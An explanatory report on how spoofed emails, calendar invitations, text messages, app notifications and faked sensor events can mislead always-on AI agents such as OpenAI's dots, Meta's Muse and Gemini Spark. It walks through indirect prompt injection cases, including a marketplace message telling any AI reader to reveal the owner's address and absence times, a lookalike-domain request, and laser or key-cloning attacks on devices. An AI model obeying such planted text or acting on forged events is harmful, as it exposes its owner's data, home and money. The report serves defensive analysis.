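# Spoofed messages and sensor events as inputs to always-on AI agents

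## What is an ambient agent, and what can go wrong with what it reads?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can search a mailbox, send a message, fill in a web form or switch on a lamp. An ambient agent is an AI agent that runs continuously and starts work when something happens, not only when a person asks. Its owner, the person it works for, connects it to accounts and devices. Each connection is called a channel, and each item that arrives on a channel is called an event. An event can be an email, a calendar invitation, a text message or a report that a door has opened.

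Other people can write to most of these channels. Anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it, and on many calendars a stranger's invitation appears beside the owner's appointments. An ambient agent therefore takes much of its input from people it does not work for, and acts on that input with its owner's accounts. Some of these people will spoof events, which means making them appear to come from a person, organisation or device that did not produce them. Events can also mislead an agent in other ways, and defences against spoofing do little about those.

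### Agents that listen for events

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, began promoting the term "ambient agent" in January 2025. In *Introducing ambient agents*, its chief executive, Harrison Chase (2025), defined ambient agents as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly" and may handle several events at a time. An event stream is the running sequence of things that happen in a connected account. Chase contrasted these agents with chatbots, which do nothing until a person types a message and usually hold one conversation at a time.

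In a conference talk, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Chase described the consequences of the change. The number of agents at work depends on how many events occur, so thousands may run at once. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so an agent can take many more steps before it reports back. And the agents "are running without you knowing that they're running". Chase also insisted that ambient does not mean fully autonomous, and described patterns in which the agent notifies its owner, asks a question or submits an action for review. Chase's example was an email assistant. By early 2025, anyone who had corresponded with Chase in the previous six months had quite possibly received a reply that the agent drafted.

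The trigger is the part of the definition that matters for security. A chatbot starts work when its user types a request, but someone other than the user, possibly a stranger, can trigger an ambient agent to work on the user's behalf.

### The products in late 2026

OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers of the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of their intended use. In one, a dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

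What a dot reads depends on what its owner connects. At launch, owners could connect more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, and could reach the same dot through the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. On the day dots launched, ChatGPT also gained automations that start when something changes in a connected app, which closely match Chase's description of an event stream.

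A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the access its owner has granted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). With permission, it can also fill in saved passwords, though the owner still approves every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Forlini also reports that dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model at the time, but that since November OpenAI has routed different tasks to different models to save computing power. This matters for security because the model that reads a given email may not be the strongest one, and models can differ in how well they resist manipulation.

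Meta launched Muse three weeks before dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a proactive agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, and takes its owner's messages in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. The machine sits in Meta's cloud and has a browser that the owner can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work. Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta, also mentioned cars. According to his *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Muse runs scheduled jobs, starts subordinate agents, writes code, and can build its own connector to any service that offers a programming interface. In early trials, Meta's staff gave Muse their inboxes, their calendars and a command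 line and let it run unattended, which Sheasha wrote "didn't always work out as planned".

Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026. Spark monitors its owner's email and organises notes, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*, and it works across Gmail and Google's document tools. It keeps running on Google's servers while the owner's phone is locked, and Google designed it to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. It also browses with Chrome and accepts tasks through a dedicated Gmail address (The Next Web, *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*, 2026). OpenAI plans something similar. Keverenge reported that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so an owner can copy one into a scheduling thread and leave it to find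 a time. The dot will then also receive messages from everyone else on the thread.

Unlike these products, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are run by their users. People install these open-source programs on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server, connect them to messaging apps, calendar, email and files, and then largely leave them alone, according to *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026). Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which now belongs to a foundation, and the company Nous Research builds Hermes Agent. MK interviewed Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw set-up tracks groceries by barcode, summarises the previous day's important Gmail messages, turns on a PC remotely and vacuums particular rooms. By May 2026, Hermes users had collected 276 use cases in one discussion thread.

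Agents of this kind often take their character from a plain text file, which MK calls a soul file. It sets out who the agent is, what it values and what it must not do without asking. These limits are just more text for the model to read, so they work only as long as the model follows them.

### The path of one event

Gizmodo (2026) described a Google demonstration that is a good example because little is at stake. Spark had listed the neighbours coming to a block party and what each planned to bring, and the document updated automatically whenever a related email came in. Suppose a neighbour now emails to promise potato salad. Products differ internally, but they all process an input like this in much the same stages.

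Some agents find the email by checking on a schedule, which Chase described as common among ambient agents. Others receive a signal from the connected app when something changes. The owner does not open the message in either case.

The message then passes through one or more layers of filtering. The mail service has already removed what it takes for spam. The agent's own trigger checks whether the message concerns something the owner wanted it to follow, in this case the party. Some makers also check for hostile content. Muse uses separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, and Sheasha says they look for prompt injection attempts, among other things. None of these filters checks whether an ordinary message is true, such as whether the neighbour really plans to make potato salad.

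The email then enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context also holds the maker's instructions, the owner's standing task, notes from memory and a description of the available tools. The model receives all of this as one long sequence. Markers can show which part came from an email, and training can teach the model to treat that part with suspicion, but the markers do not guarantee that the model will keep the neighbour's words separate from the owner's.

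The model chooses its next step based on this mixture. It may ignore the email, mention it to the owner, ask a question or act. Here it acts by producing a tool call, a structured request to add a line to the document, which ordinary software carries out using the owner's access. Permissions apply at this point. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when the model may read from a connected account and when it may take an action there. If the permission exists, the document service receives a valid request from the owner's account and has no basis for refusing it. The request may not show that a neighbour's email prompted it.

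The agent may also save notes about what it reads. LangChain's tools include a long-term store that agents can search by meaning, and a dot's memory carries over between the ChatGPT app and text messages. A note can remain after the email it came from is gone, and it can stop showing where the information came from. For example, "the neighbour wrote that there will be potato salad" can become "there will be potato salad". When the agent draws up a shopping list a week later, it may treat the second version as fact.

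### A forged source, a planted instruction, a false fact

None of this does any harm in the potato salad example, but the same path also carries harmful events. These fall into three kinds that need different defences.

The most familiar problem is a forged source. A stranger sends an email under the landlord's name and asks for a copy of the tenancy agreement. The agent sends it, and the stranger now has the signature, address and rent of the agent's owner. A real landlord might well have made the same request, but the agent would have had no reason to comply if it had known who sent the email.

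Now suppose the owner is selling a bicycle through an online marketplace. The marketplace sends a notification quoting a buyer's message, which includes a line telling any AI that reads it to reply with the owner's home address and the times when nobody is home. Every check on the notification's sender will pass because the marketplace did send it, even though the buyer wrote the harmful instruction inside.

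Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content the agent reads, so that it does something its owner did not ask for. A prompt is the text that a model responds to. In a direct injection, the person using the model types the hostile instruction. In an indirect one, the agent reads it in an email, a web page or a calendar entry while doing another job. The attack works because language models learn to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and their context has no fixed boundary between instructions they should follow and text they should only read. Sheasha writes that an agent like Muse "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and Meta offers up to $130,000 for a demonstrated prompt injection that affects a single user. Meta trained the model to be aware of such attacks but designed the rest of the system, including a gatekeeper called Sentinel, on the assumption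 that an attack may succeed.

A false fact can mislead an agent even if the sender is genuine and the message contains no instruction. Suppose a dot watches its owner's internet bill, and a newsletter from a real price-comparison site wrongly reports that the provider will raise its charge by $20 next month. The dot looks for other deals, finds one that seems better and recommends switching. The owner trusts the dot and leaves a contract that was cheaper than the new one. The site may have made an honest mistake, or a rival provider may have fed it the number, but the agent behaves the same way in either case.

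A filter that looks for instructions can work correctly and still pass this newsletter. It checks the text for signs that somebody is trying to direct the agent, such as a command aimed at an AI or an attempt to override earlier orders. The newsletter has none. It makes a false claim about a price, and the filter can't tell that the claim is false because it doesn't see the provider's records. Weeks earlier, the owner had told the agent in good faith to look for something cheaper if the bill went up. Anyone who can send the agent a false report of a price increase can therefore trigger that search without giving it an instruction.

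Looking up the price in the owner's account with the provider, or waiting for the bill, might close this gap, but more sensitive filtering would not. These checks take time and sometimes require extra access, and the agent must recognise which facts its next action depends on.

Filters also have trouble with requests, because ordinary correspondence is full of them. People write to ask for a document, a different meeting time or a reply by Friday, and an agent that ignored every such request would be useless as an assistant. Spark is designed to take its tasks by email. So a filter cannot remove everything that reads like an instruction. It has to separate the requests the agent should honour from those it should not, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell them apart.

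### Authenticity, authority and truth

Authenticity is whether an event really comes from its apparent source. Authority is whether that source is entitled to have the agent take the requested action. Truth is whether the event's content is correct. People tend not to separate these questions when reading their mail, because a letter that really comes from the bank is usually correct and usually asks for something the bank is entitled to ask for. An agent that doesn't separate them will treat an event that passes one of these tests as if it had passed all three.

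Authenticity, truth and authority are separate properties, and a message can easily have some without the others. The marketplace notification is authentic, but its buyer has no authority over the owner's address. The newsletter is authentic but false. A forged airline message might give the correct new departure gate, and an agent that passed it on would do no harm, at least that time.

A sender's authority also depends on the action requested. A plumber may move their own visit from Tuesday to Wednesday, and a good agent would update the calendar. But the plumber may not have the agent unlock the back door unless the owner has agreed to that, even if the message is just as authentic. Checking the sender can't distinguish the two requests, because the difference comes from the owner's arrangements with the plumber. Similarly, in the scheduling thread that OpenAI has in mind for dots, each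 participant has authority over their own free hours and very little else.

With OpenAI's text-messaging feature for dots, only the owner can text the dot, and the dot can text only the owner. As long as the owner controls the phone and the account, a message sent this way is authentic and comes from someone with authority, though it may still be mistaken. The restriction applies only to text messages, and the same dot may also be reading an inbox that anyone can write to.

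### Why running unattended matters

Indirect prompt injection can also affect chatbots that act only on request. A chatbot asked to summarise a web page or search a mailbox can encounter a planted instruction there. But the owner has chosen the task and when to run it, is probably looking at the screen, and may notice if a request to summarise the morning's mail produces something else.

An ambient agent sees each event before any person does. People discard much fraudulent mail half-consciously, because the tone is wrong or they have no account with the bank it claims to be from. That sorting doesn't happen when the agent reads the mail first, and the owner may later see a summary, the result, or nothing.

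The makers require the owner's approval at certain points. Dots need it for purchases, and their unprompted background research uses read-only tools, according to Keverenge's report on the launch. These measures limit what a bad event can directly cause, but the agent asks for approval only after it has read the event, treated it as genuine or not, and written a proposal in its own words. An owner who approves a refund request is judging that proposal, and may never see the email that prompted it.

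The sender of a false message can choose when to deceive an ambient agent, because they can expect it to read the message soon after it arrives, whereas someone who wants to deceive a chatbot's user has to wait for that user to ask about the right thing. A false delivery notice is more plausible on a day when a parcel is due, and a message about a change of plan works best when there is no time left to check it. The sender can also write while the agent's owner is asleep and least able to step in. Google advertises Spark as working "even while you're sleeping". If the first attempt fails, sending a second email takes almost no effort.

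## What do emails, invitations, texts and notifications prove about their sender?

An ambient agent usually reads a message before its owner does, so it has to judge the sender from whatever information the channel supplies. Email has cryptographic checks, but they cover only a domain name. A text message may identify its sender only by a name the sender typed. On some channels the sender is checked, but the result stays on a server and never reaches the agent.

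### Three email checks

The original email protocols let a sender put any address in the From line, much as a letter writer can put any return address on an envelope. Mail services later added three checks on the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. All three use technical records that the domain's holder publishes in a public directory called the Domain Name System (DNS).

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the machine that delivers the message. A domain's holder publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on that list. However, SPF examines the return address that servers use for undeliverable mail, which readers hardly ever see. The From line can name a different domain, and SPF will still pass.

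With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system digitally signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from DNS to verify the signature. A valid signature shows that a system holding the signing domain's key signed those parts and that nobody has altered them since. The signing domain need not match the domain in the From line. Companies that send newsletters for other businesses, for example, often sign with their own domain.

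A third standard, DMARC, connects these results to the address that people read. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the current version. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it on 20 May 2026 and moved the protocol to its Standards Track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The rule is short:

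DMARC passes if (SPF passes and its domain is aligned) or (DKIM passes and its domain is aligned).

"Aligned" means that the domain matches the one in the From line. Strict alignment requires the two to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they share an organisational domain, the highest domain still under the same administration. Under relaxed alignment, a signature from mail.bank.example can therefore support an address at bank.example. The domain's holder picks the mode and publishes a policy for messages that fail: do nothing, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder) or reject them. The receiving service may ignore that policy.

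A DMARC pass means that the domain's holder authorised this use of the domain. According to Herr and Levine, it "does not guarantee that delivery to the recipient's inbox would be safe". It also doesn't identify a person, because DMARC authenticates only the domain. When a message from a gmail.com address passes, the reader still relies on Google's sign-in system for the part before the @ sign. If a thief has the password to a friend's account, messages the thief sends from it also pass.

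Many domains still lack this protection. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, found that 58.1% of the domains it observed published a DMARC record. Of those, 64.0%, or about 37% of all observed domains, asked receivers to quarantine or reject mail that failed the check. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells email security, examined the 1.8 million most popular domains and found records on 52.1% of them, up from 47.7% a year earlier. Only 411,935, or about 23% of the domains examined, had an enforcing policy. In an article for RIPE Labs, Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a record, of which 46.9% enforced it on all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

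The three counts use different sets of domains, which probably explains much of the difference between them. They count domains rather than messages, so they don't show what share of the mail in an ordinary inbox is protected. DMARC records are more common among organisations that run their mail on the big platforms. After adjusting for domain popularity, the Internet Society found them on 89.4% of domains using Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google Workspace.

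If a domain publishes a DMARC record that asks for no action against messages that fail authentication, the receiving server can still detect that a forged message failed, but may deliver it anyway. An agent that could see the result of that check would have good reason to be careful with the message.

### A lookalike domain that passes every check

The previous section described a stranger who emails under a landlord's name and asks for a copy of the tenancy agreement. Suppose the landlord is a letting agency whose domain, harbourlettings.example, has a DMARC policy of reject. A message that forges that domain from an unauthorised server will fail the DMARC check, and most large mail services will refuse it. The stranger therefore registers harbour-lettings.example, with a hyphen, and publishes the same kinds of records as an honest business.

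The receiving server looks up the new domain's SPF record and finds the stranger's server listed there, because the stranger wrote the record. The DKIM signature verifies against the stranger's public key. DMARC passes, even under strict alignment, because the signing domain and the From domain are identical. The stranger has also typed "Harbour Lettings" as the display name, the free-text label that mail programs show beside or instead of the address.

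All of these checks worked correctly. The message comes from harbour-lettings.example, and the holder of that domain authorised it. Herr and Levine state that DMARC addresses only the forging of an exact domain, not visually similar domain names or misleading display names. An agent that treated a DMARC pass as proof that the message came from the letting agency would therefore be making an inference that the standard doesn't support.

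The agent can identify the stranger by checking the owner's records. The owner has two years of correspondence with the address without the hyphen and none with the other one, and the lease gives the agency's contact details. DMARC makes it harder for an impostor to exploit that history. If mail from the agency's domain has always passed, a new message that passes belongs to the same stream, and the agent can reasonably apply what it knows about that stream. A pass from a domain the owner has never dealt with shows only that a new correspondent has set up their mail properly.

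### What forwarding does to the checks

Genuine mail can fail too, often because it was forwarded. Suppose an owner's old university address forwards everything to Gmail. Gmail receives the letting agency's message from the university's server, which is not on the agency's list, so SPF fails. If the university substitutes its own return address, SPF passes for the university's domain but doesn't align with the agency's. DKIM normally still passes because the signature travels with the message, and one aligned pass is enough.

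Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often edit the messages they forward. Adding a footer or a subject tag changes the signed text and breaks the signature, so the message fails DMARC even though its author wrote it. Many lists avoid this by putting their own address in the From line. The message then passes, but the pass verifies only the list, and the author is identified only by a name the list supplies.

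The IETF has also published an experimental protocol called Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each intermediary signs a record of the authentication results it saw when the message arrived. A receiver can use that record to accept a forwarded message that would otherwise fail, but it has to trust the intermediary, since a dishonest one could sign a false record. An agent should therefore treat a DMARC failure as missing evidence, not as proof of forgery. Discarding every failing message would lose some real ones.

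When a person forwards an email by hand, their mail program writes a new message that contains a copy of the old one. The checks cover the person who forwarded it, but the quoted sender, date and text are ordinary typing that anyone could have edited. Agents with their own addresses will receive many of these messages. Gemini Spark already accepts tasks by email, and OpenAI plans addresses for dots. When an owner forwards a stranger's message and asks the agent to deal with it, the request is authentic, but the source of the stranger's message is still unchecked. Even if the forwarded email passes every check, that doesn't settle how much weight the stranger's message deserves.

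### Which results reach an agent

The receiving mail server usually writes the results of these checks into a header called Authentication-Results. Mail programs hide this header, but software that can read the full headers can find it. An agent's connection to the mailbox often doesn't give it the full headers.

Many agents connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to language models. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced on 24 November that Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and other Workspace products were generally available. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the fields an agent receives when it reads a Gmail thread: the sender's address, the display names, the recipients, the date, the subject, the body, the attachments and Gmail's labels. None of these fields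 holds an SPF, DKIM or DMARC result. A separate field for the raw message would include the headers, but Gmail fills it only when the agent requests a raw format, which the thread-reading tool does not offer. For the tool that reads a single message, the reference gives the key headers as Subject, From, To, Cc and Date.

The agent learns of Gmail's spam decision indirectly. When it lists threads without a search query, Gmail leaves out spam and trash by default, so the agent can infer that Gmail did not classify the remaining messages as spam. Gmail may well have used DMARC in deciding this, but the agent can't tell a message that passed every check from one that failed and seemed harmless enough to deliver.

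This gap may soon affect more agents. According to *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026), from 1 February 2027 agents must use the MCP servers instead of the older Gmail programming interface. The older interface can return complete headers, so a careful developer could read the authentication results from them. Google could close the gap by adding one field, and agents that look up the available tools each time they run would get it without any work by their developers. Google's own agent may already receive more than the tools for outside developers provide.

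In the same reference, Google tells agents to use display names "verbatim when referring to people" and not to guess a name from an address. This stops a model from inventing names, but in the lookalike example the agent would report that Harbour Lettings wants a copy of the tenancy agreement, and the owner would never see the hyphen in the address. The agent has both the name and the address, so it could first compare the address with the owner's contacts, then show both the name and the address in its summary.

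### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation is a small data file that normally travels by email. The IETF's iCalendar standard defines the file's format, and the filename usually ends in .ics. A related standard, iTIP, defines scheduling messages such as requests, replies, counter-proposals and cancellations, and another, iMIP, specifies how to send them by email. Each file has an organiser field containing an address and, often, a name. Under iTIP, the organiser may change or cancel the meeting, while invitees may only reply or propose changes.

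The sender's software writes the organiser field of a calendar invitation as part of the message's content. DMARC checks only the From address of the email carrying the invitation, so a pass doesn't show that the organiser is real. The two addresses can differ for good reasons, since people forward invitations and assistants send them for their managers. Under iMIP, software is therefore meant to read the organiser from the calendar file and not infer it from the email's sender. The iTIP standard lists impersonation of an organiser as a threat and relies on the system that carries the message to authenticate the organiser. For email, iMIP specifies S/MIME, which signs messages with personal certificates that few people outside large organisations use. A calendar service can compare the two addresses and warn about a mismatch, but an unsigned invitation from another service is no better evidence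 of its organiser than an email's text is of its author.

Settings then control whether a stranger's event appears on the calendar. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those the owner has answered by email. A known sender is someone in the owner's contacts or organisation, or someone the owner has interacted with before. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced the known-sender option in July of that year.

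Sources disagree about which invitations Google Calendar adds automatically by default. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders* (2026) states that Google adds events only if the owner has interacted with the sender. *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, thenote.app's summary of an August 2026 Google announcement, gives the default as "From everyone". The summary concerns Workspace, the version for organisations, so personal accounts may differ. According to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*, an organisation's administrator sets the starting value and users can override it. The August change lets administrators limit which options users have. An agent's maker would therefore have to check the setting on each account.

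Brown University changed everyone's calendar setting from "From everyone" to known senders after a global rise in calendar phishing, according to its *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*. Fake events had been appearing on people's calendars, often without an email, and getting past the university's anti-phishing services.

Microsoft's calendar has a similar weakness. Exchange, its mail and calendar server, normally puts an incoming invitation on a user's calendar as tentative before the user replies. An Exchange setting controls whether the server does this for meetings from outside the organisation, but Outlook programs can also process invitations themselves, so the outcome depends on both the server and the program. In either case, "tentative" describes the user's reply and doesn't indicate any doubt about the sender.

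The known-sender option keeps strangers' events off the calendar, but it offers less protection to an agent that also reads the inbox, because Google still emails the invitation to the owner and the agent can read the same text there. "Known" also describes the sender's relationship with the owner rather than an authentication result, and the agent can change that relationship. If the agent replies to a stranger from the owner's account, Google may count the reply as an interaction and add that person's later invitations automatically.

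Malicious calendar invitations have increased sharply this year, according to figures from two email security companies in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026). Check Point counted a few thousand in April, over 118,000 in September and over 740,000 in the first half of October. Sublime Security recorded a 1,216% increase from July to August. Both companies counted what their own products caught, so better detection may explain part of the growth, but they saw the same trend. The campaigns target people and mostly try to steal Microsoft passwords. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that the same route works against agents, using emails and invitations sent to users of Google's Gemini assistant.

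The title of Zorz's article refers to a gap between mail and calendar systems. Because they use different protocols, a security product can quarantine an email while its event stays on the calendar. Mark Morris, an engineer at Sublime, described the risk to a puzzled employee who later finds the meeting. An agent that prepares a morning schedule would find it too, and the calendar entry may not show that the mail filter rejected the original email. Zorz advises security teams to make sure that removing a malicious email also removes its event.

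### Text messages

An SMS message carries an originating address, which can be a phone number or a name of up to eleven characters. A business normally sends its texts through a messaging company and supplies the name, called a sender ID, with each message. The SMS standard has no way to tie a name to an organisation. Whether anyone checks the name depends on the messaging company, the operators along the route and the law of the country where the phone is.

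Phones group messages by sender ID, so a forged text can appear in the same thread as real ones. In December 2021, fraudsters sent texts under the name of OCBC, a bank in Singapore, which appeared below the bank's genuine notices. About 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million. An agent that reads the whole thread for context would find years of real bank messages above the forged one and might treat them as evidence that it is genuine.

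Some texts never pass through a mobile operator, so operators' spam filters can't catch them. A fake base station, or SMS blaster, is a radio device that imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it. It usually moves them to 2G, an old standard in which phones don't verify the network. The attacker can then text those phones under any sender name. Android lets people turn 2G off, which blocks the usual form of the attack. The device's range is short, so the attacker has to be near the victims, and the attack can't reach an agent that receives texts only through a cloud service.

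A phone number is harder to fake than a name, but it belongs to a subscription, not a person. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the operator to move somebody's number to a different SIM card. Texts from that number are then technically authentic, even though the criminal is sending them. The criminal also receives the victim's incoming texts, including login codes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies codes sent over the phone network as restricted for reasons like this. The owner's number can be swapped too, which weakens OpenAI's rule that only the owner can text a dot.

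Telephone calls have a stronger system, called STIR/SHAKEN. The operator where a call begins signs a statement about the calling number, and the operator at the other end verifies the signature. Level A, the highest, means that the first operator knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but can't confirm the number, and level C means only that the call entered its network at a particular point. Even a level A call can come from a dishonest customer using their own number. American rules required large operators to adopt the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. The IETF published an extension for messages in 2023, but the American requirement does not cover texts, so an agent should not treat a familiar number on a text as if an operator had signed for it.

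### What registries of sender names have achieved

Several countries have tried to make sender names reliable by law. Singapore set up a registry in March 2022, after the OCBC fraud, and made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023 for organisations that send texts under a name. If an organisation has not registered, phones in Singapore display "Likely-SCAM" in place of the name it chose. This is unusually convenient for an agent because the warning is in the sender field itself, so any software that can read the text can also read the warning.

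Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, reported that scams by SMS fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, when registration was still voluntary. The first of those quarters included the OCBC fraud, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Singapore's police reported that total scam cases rose from 31,728 in 2022 to 46,563 in 2023, many of them on social media and messaging apps. The registry seems to have made SMS more trustworthy while criminals turned to other channels, which matters for an agent that reads all of them.

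Australia chose a similar scheme under its Communications and Media Authority. Its rules require texts with unregistered sender names to carry the label "Unverified" from 1 July 2026, so there has been little time to measure the effect. The UK took a voluntary approach. An industry body, the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, runs a registry where banks and other organisations can list their names, and participating companies block imitations. This protects the listed names, but an unlisted name isn't grounds for suspicion, because many honest senders never joined.

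A registry doesn't help with ordinary phone numbers. It also doesn't help with messages from a fake base station, because they never pass through the operator that would apply the label. A registered name helps verify which organisation sent a message, but not whether everything in the message is true.

### Notifications

A notification is a message from an app to the phone's owner. On Android, the owner can let another app, such as an agent, read every notification. Android itself supplies the identifier of the app that posted each one, so a game can't post a notification that Android attributes to a bank's app. Updates to an installed app must carry its developer's signature, which stops anyone else from replacing the app with software that has the same identifier.

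Android can verify which app posted a notification, but not whether the title and text are true, because the app writes them. If a chat app posts a notification with the title "Mum", Android can verify only that the chat app posted it. The chat app can identify the account that sent the message. The name "Mum" may come from the owner's contacts, which is fairly reliable, or from a profile name that the sender chose. Android lets apps attach a record of the sender, with a lasting key or a link to a contact, but apps can leave these out.

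An agent that used the app's icon to decide how far to trust the marketplace notification from the previous section would trust the buyer as much as the marketplace. Websites that the owner once allowed to send notifications also send them through the browser, so those notifications carry the browser's app identifier.

A notification is often a copy of a message that reached the phone another way. Gmail's notification of a new email shows the sender's display name and the opening words, but may omit the sender's address. An agent with access to the inbox would do better to open the original email there. The notification is enough for the agent to start work, but it is a poor basis for deciding who sent the email.

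### Display names and account identifiers

The distinction between a display name and an account identifier applies to all four channels. A display name is text for people to read, and the user can usually change it at will. An account identifier is a value that the service assigns or controls, such as an email address, a phone number or the string of characters that Slack gives each member. Two people who both appear as "Anna" in one Slack workspace still have different identifiers.

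Agents that take orders through chat apps have to recognise their owner. If an agent's instructions say to obey Anna, anyone who can call themselves Anna may be able to command it. Language models work from the text they are given, and a name is the most obvious indication in that text of who sent a message. Researchers have tried changing a display name to test a live agent. Ordinary software can check for an exact match between identifiers before the model reads anything, and the wording of a message can't influence that check.

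An identifier shows that a message came from the same account as earlier messages. It doesn't show who opened the account, so the agent's owner has to connect it to a person once by some other means, such as exchanging addresses face to face. The person using an account can also change, because thieves take over accounts and phone operators eventually give old numbers to new customers. A long record with one identifier is therefore good evidence of who sent a routine message, but weaker evidence when the sender suddenly asks for something they have never asked for before.

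### The channels side by side

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the checks establish | What they leave open | Does the agent see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | DMARC: the holder of the From domain authorised its use | The person, the display name, lookalike domains, stolen accounts, quoted text | Often not; Google's Gmail tools for agents list no field for it |
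| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can email the owner, depending on the calendar's settings | The domain of the email that carried it | The organiser field, the title and the description | Rarely; the event can outlast a quarantined email |
| SMS with a sender name | Customers of messaging companies, and anyone nearby with a fake base station | In Singapore and Australia, whether an organisation registered the name; elsewhere often nothing | The sender, where no registry applies; the truth of the text everywhere | Yes, where a warning label replaces the name |
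| SMS from a phone number | Anyone with a phone, and some senders who falsify the number | Usually, which subscription sent it | Who holds the phone, SIM swaps, reassigned numbers | The agent sees the number but no signed proof of it |
| App notification | Any app or website that may post one, and anyone who can write to people through that app | Which app posted it | The person named in the title, and the text | Yes for the app; for the person only if the app adds an identifier |
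| Chat message | Members of the workspace, or anyone if the account accepts strangers | Which account sent it | Who is using the account, and the display name | Yes, if the connection passes on the account identifier |

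## Can an agent rely on what sensors and smart-home devices report?

An attacker can fake a front-door sensor's "opened" report at several points, even though an agent might reasonably trust it more than an email because no person wrote it. Normally, the sensor responds to a physical event, the device sends a message to a hub (the box or program that connects a home's devices), and the hub or a cloud service passes the event on to the agent. An attacker can feed the sensor a false signal, send messages in the device's name, or forge the event inside the hub or cloud service. These attacks need different kinds of access, and a defence against one may do nothing to stop the others.

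Genuine, uncompromised devices can also give an agent false information. Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic fitted an office with smart devices for *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (2019). A window shade acknowledged commands while it was stuck, and a radiator valve failed to detect that a blocked pin had left it heating constantly.

### A false signal at the sensor

Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues demonstrated an attack on the sensor itself in *Light Commands* (2020). A microphone converts the movement of a thin membrane into an electrical signal. They found that light of varying brightness can produce the same kind of signal, so a laser aimed at a microphone can deliver a voice command without any sound. The attack worked on products that used Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal, from up to 110 metres away, but it required a clear line of sight to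 the microphone. Many of the products did not properly check who was speaking, so a laser command could unlock the front door if the owner had connected a smart lock.

Encryption doesn't prevent attackers from using light to inject commands into a microphone, because the genuine device is correctly reporting what its microphone picked up. A cover can block light from reaching the microphone's membrane, and a device with several microphones can reject a command that only one of them received.

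The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes similar attacks on vehicles. In one, false GPS signals redirect vehicles into restricted zones. In another, laser signals make a car's distance sensor register an obstacle that isn't there, which triggers emergency braking.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that smart-home assistants increasingly use models that process video and sound directly. Dialogue from a television can then reach the model in the same form as a request from the owner, so a false command no longer requires a laser, or even an attacker.

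### A copy of a genuine device

Matter is a common standard for smart-home devices. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, launched it in October 2022 with the backing of Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, and by November 2024 it was in millions of homes. When a device joins a home's Matter network, the hub, which Matter calls the controller, issues it a certificate. The device and the controller then use secret keys to prove their identities to each other, and they encrypt their messages. These checks are much stronger than the sender checks on email or texts. A stranger who knows that a home has a certain smart plug can't simply send a message in the plug's name.

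The check establishes that the sender holds the device's key. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) examines what happens when somebody copies that key. The attacker first needs time alone with the device, which a landlord, short-term tenant, repair visitor or controlling partner might have. Opening a commercial smart plug and copying its memory took about 20 minutes. The plug stored its private key unencrypted, so the researchers could then make a development board (a bare circuit board for prototyping) behave as the plug.

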